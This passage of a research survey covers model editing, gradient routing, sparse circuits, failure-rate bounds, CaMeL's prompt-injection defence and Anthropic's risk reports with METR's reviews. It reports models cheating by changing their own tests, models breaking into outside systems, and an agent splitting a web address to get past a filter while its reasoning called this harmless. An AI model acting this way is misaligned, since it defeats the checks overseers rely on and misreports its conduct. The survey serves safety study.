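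The unedited model could also barely tell hazards from harmless cases. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless ones. The experiment is evidence against the claim that a developer can find the responsible concept and fix the output, but it doesn't show whether concept edits work better on tasks the model can already do.

### Routing knowledge into removable parts

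In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to separate a model into parts, using masks that limit which weights each example can adjust. If text about biology can adjust only certain weights, a developer can later delete those weights and, ideally, the knowledge of biology with them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology could update only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off for some of the other articles so that the model would not come to depend on them.

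The masking guarantees that no article labeled as biology directly changed the weights that remain after deletion, but those weights may still contain biology learned from articles on medicine or chemistry. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues found that when 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. The unlabeled Spanish text still mostly updated the reserved weights, because those weights already handled Spanish.

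Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia model on biology to see how fast the knowledge came back. The model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to match one from which nothing had been removed. After RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, recovery took only 50 steps. A model that had never seen articles on biology or neighboring subjects also needed 350 steps, so the deletion resisted retraining as well as leaving the articles out did. Their method needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. Removal does not protect against a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

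In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). A provider could then switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that data. The removal also held up about as well under retraining, whereas retraining mostly reversed the effect of a method applied after training. However, the retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the ability. Their masking is also looser, since specialist text in the four-subject experiments also updated the shared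 weights about half the time.

Routing can remove behavior as well as knowledge. In October, Ward, Hu and colleagues (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. The model also returns the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by changing the test. Their monitor caught only one kind of cheating. When they penalized the cases it caught, the model learned a different cheat and used it in about 26 percent of its answers. When they instead let flagged answers update only a removable set of weights, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of its answers with those weights in place and almost never without them. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

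That result covers even kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect. The method does not guarantee this, because unflagged cheating can still update the weights that stay. Ward and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions that included cheating.

### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI separated a model's parts without choosing any concepts or subjects. They trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons. For 20 simple tasks, the circuits that performed them were about 16 times smaller than in an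 ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, while deleting everything else preserved that performance.

One circuit uses nine connections to close a quotation with the matching mark, the same behavior that Somani studied. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a developer who changed those components would have to check the other 32 for side effects. Among these language models, this list of connections is the closest equivalent to the list of "assignable" locations in a Java contract. It is much longer for a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, whose main components have 283 connections, with another 1,217 from related parts.

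Gao and colleagues used their understanding of that second circuit to predict a bug. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. On long nested lists, the model closed one bracket where it needed two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

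They therefore also tried using a sparse model to edit an ordinary one. They took a trained ordinary model and trained a sparse model to match its computations, along with maps between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and used the maps to apply that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit to another behavior had a weaker effect. Inside the ordinary model, the change again passes through densely connected layers, so the developer no longer has a short list of connections to check.

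## Failure-rate bounds, outside checks and safety reviews

A developer who edits a language model can test it on a random sample of prompts and work out how often it might fail on similar prompts. This doesn't require a proof covering every prompt or a short list of connections to check, neither of which is usually available for an ordinary language model.

### The rule of three

Suppose the edited model fails on a random prompt with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 percent upper bound, the developer finds the p that would make such a clean run only 5 percent likely:

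(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1 percent, which allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. One failure in the same 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

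The tests have to be independent. If the developer wrote 300 requests and reworded each one ten ways, the model might fail on all ten versions of a request or on none. The 3,000 tests would then count as only 300, and the bound would be 1 percent.

The bound also depends on the judge noticing failures. If the judge catches only half of them, a run with no detected failures bounds the true rate at 0.2 percent instead of 0.1. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. During security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked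 suspicious, and found no others as serious.

### When the bound stops applying

The rule applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 1 percent of the test prompts are jailbreaks, and the edited model fails on 5 percent of jailbreaks and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 0.05 percent, which is within the 0.1 percent bound, and it has a 22 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If jailbreaks then grow to 20 percent of traffic, the same model's failure rate rises to 1 percent, ten times the bound.

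A developer can allow in advance for some change in the distribution of prompts. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate can't exceed k times the original bound. Jailbreaks became 20 times as common in the example, so the adjusted bound is 2 percent, and it holds. But an attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it every time. If that prompt was one in a billion in the test distribution, k is a billion and the bound is useless.

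Tuning the edit on the test prompts also makes the bound less reliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 steering vectors, each with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent. Each vector has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and the developer would choose a vector that passed. Testing the chosen vector on new prompts solves this. Without new prompts, the developer can divide the allowed 5 percent chance of error by 20, which raises the bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.2 percent, but this works only if they count every version they tried.

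### Proving that a model can fail

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, rather than across a distribution of prompts. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so it might refuse the same request thousands of times and then answer it.

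A model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.01, then continues in one particular harmful way with probability 0.2. That path has probability 0.002. If a search also finds a separate harmful path with probability 0.0005, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.0025, and searching more of the tree can only raise this lower bound.

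The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues use activations to decide where to look. They compute a difference-of-means vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model. The search then favors fairly probable partial answers whose activations point along that vector. If the vector is poor, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is less useful, but it is still true. The proof does not depend on what the vector represents, so it avoids the main weakness of steering vectors.

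The table compares the proven lower bounds with the 95 percent upper bounds from ordinary sampling. Both methods generated about 1,000 tokens in total for each request.

| Request | Model | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients, for an "authorised person" | Phi-4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 26.4% |
| Explosive ingredients, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
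| Software for hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.9% |

Sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bounds were all zero. Its upper bounds are high because few answers fit into 1,000 tokens. The 26.4 percent bound comes from only 12 answers.

A lower bound can show that a model is capable of failing, but not that it is safe. At a temperature of 0.8, the true probability for the bomb request could be anywhere from 6 in ten million to about 5 percent. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and the probability varies with it. At 0.2, the proven bound for the same request was more than a trillion times lower.

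The proof also assumes that the harm classifier's labels are correct and that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. In the first three experiments, the classifier counted any answer containing one of three listed terms as harmful. Some of the answers it counted as harmful for the Wi-Fi request warned that hacking is illegal and then named Scapy, a general-purpose tool for working with network traffic. In these experiments, the theorem bounds how often the model mentions a listed term, which is much easier to specify than harm.

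### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers usually want a failure rate across many prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, where plain sampling needs too much computation. At a billion uses a day, even a failure rate of 1 in a billion would mean about one failure a day.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several estimation methods on small transformers. One of them, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one prompt in a million is dangerous, and an evaluator draws half the sample from dangerous prompts. Each failure on a dangerous prompt then counts as two millionths of a failure. If 40 percent of the sample fails, all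 on dangerous prompts, the estimated failure rate is 0.4 × 2 in a million, or 0.8 in a million.

Another approach is to fit a simple distribution to a sample of the model's internal values and extrapolate to values too rare to appear in the sample. On one of the small models, the average error score was 2.2 for the best importance sampling method, 3.8 for the best extrapolation method and 6.5 for a constant guess.

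*Estimating Rare Events* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one sample in ten reaches the first level of a danger score, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million. The evaluator can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample. But the method has to approximate how activations are distributed, so it mostly overestimates the probability of rare events, which is better for a safety check than underestimating it.

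Nazeri and colleagues point out that none of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the evaluator doesn't know about some kind of dangerous prompt and so rarely draws it. They cite work by Angell and colleagues that uses unsafe versions of a model to find its rare harmful answers. An edit that makes a model unsafe could therefore help to estimate the original model's failure rate.

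### Rules in the code around the model

Ordinary code can limit the damage a model does when it fails, even if nobody knows how often it will fail. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. It protects them against prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains instructions meant to take over the agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two models, a planner that never sees untrusted content and a quarantined model that reads that content but makes no decisions.

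Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the file he requested in his last message. The planner writes a short program that fetches the message, uses the quarantined model only to extract the file name, and sends that file to Bob. If the message also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the agent won't do it, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

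The message could still trick the quarantined model into naming a confidential file. So CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks the developer's rules before every tool call. If the rules don't allow Bob to see the file, the interpreter blocks the email.

Untrusted text therefore can't add steps to the program, and the tools can't send data where the rules forbid it. These guarantees hold whatever the quarantined model writes, so a developer could steer that model or edit its weights without weakening these guarantees. Editing the planner is riskier because a damaged planner could write a bad program in response to a harmless request, although the rules would still limit what that program could do.

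The guarantee assumes that the rules and the interpreter are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the planner writes programs in a restricted form of Python, and that features such as exceptions, which Python uses to handle errors, prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private number is above 100, anyone who sees the error learns that the number is above 100.

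Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84 percent for an agent without this protection. Some loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

CaMeL also does not prevent several kinds of harm. If a hotel's web page contains fake reviews, the agent may follow the right steps and still recommend a bad hotel. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not stop someone from asking for dangerous instructions. It also cannot check whether the advice in an answer is good.

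### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

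ReachECO's repair of a car's controller fits this pattern on a small scale. The equations of motion are the world model, the specification forbids collisions, and the calculation of reachable states is the verifier.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for more general systems. For a chatbot, the model would have to predict how people act on the answers they get. The proposal calls for a model of all future effects relevant to the specification. If feasible, the model should also allow for more outcomes than can really happen. The guarantee doesn't cover real dangers that the model omits, but if the model allows for too many dangers, the verifier can't approve anything useful.

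In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, partly because prediction errors can lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose a world model rates 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly but mistakenly rates one dangerous plan the highest. A system that always follows the top-rated plan will choose the dangerous one.

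*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection by pointing out that a world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification and the setting, not complete. This is a good reply for a car's controller but less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose setting includes almost anything its users might do.

### Safety cases

Companies that release general-purpose models rely on arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made such an argument about Anthropic's models and concluded that the risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

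Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the estimate to low. The report divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds limited to particular contexts. For each, the expected harm is the probability that it occurs, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepts this formula but calls it an accounting identity and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic instead supports its conclusion with eight claims, based largely on tests and experience with earlier models.

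Several of these claims depend on another claim in the set, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to evade the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic supports this claim mainly with tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. But a model that recognized such a test could hide its abilities.

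### What the models' internals added

Anthropic looked for hidden test recognition partly with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction even if the description is false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of evidence gives some reassurance about covert capabilities.

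The August report also used these descriptions to interpret an incident. According to *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to fetch a web page although its instructions barred it from the internet. After a filter blocked the request, the agent split the address into pieces to get past the filter. Its written reasoning called this a harmless test of the connection, but the readings of its activations indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

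Evidence from the model's internals therefore supported parts of the argument, but none of the eight claims is about what an internal edit guarantees. Another Anthropic risk report lists exploratory interpretability as one of several pieces of evidence for a single claim, that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment depends much more on internals. It covers any computation that could influence the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical or clearly objectionable, even if the output looks harmless. Anthropic notes in the definition that this understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet.

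### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

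The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could read the company's account of its models' activations but could not examine the activations themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment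 of evidence they can't see, whereas anyone can rerun the seL4 proofs on their own computer.

A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. In August, weakness at solving problems without writing out the reasoning was part of the evidence against covert capabilities. In December, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey takes this as a reason to monitor models' activations directly. Developers would need to measure how often such a monitor misses something, and measure it again after any internal edit that changes the activations it reads.
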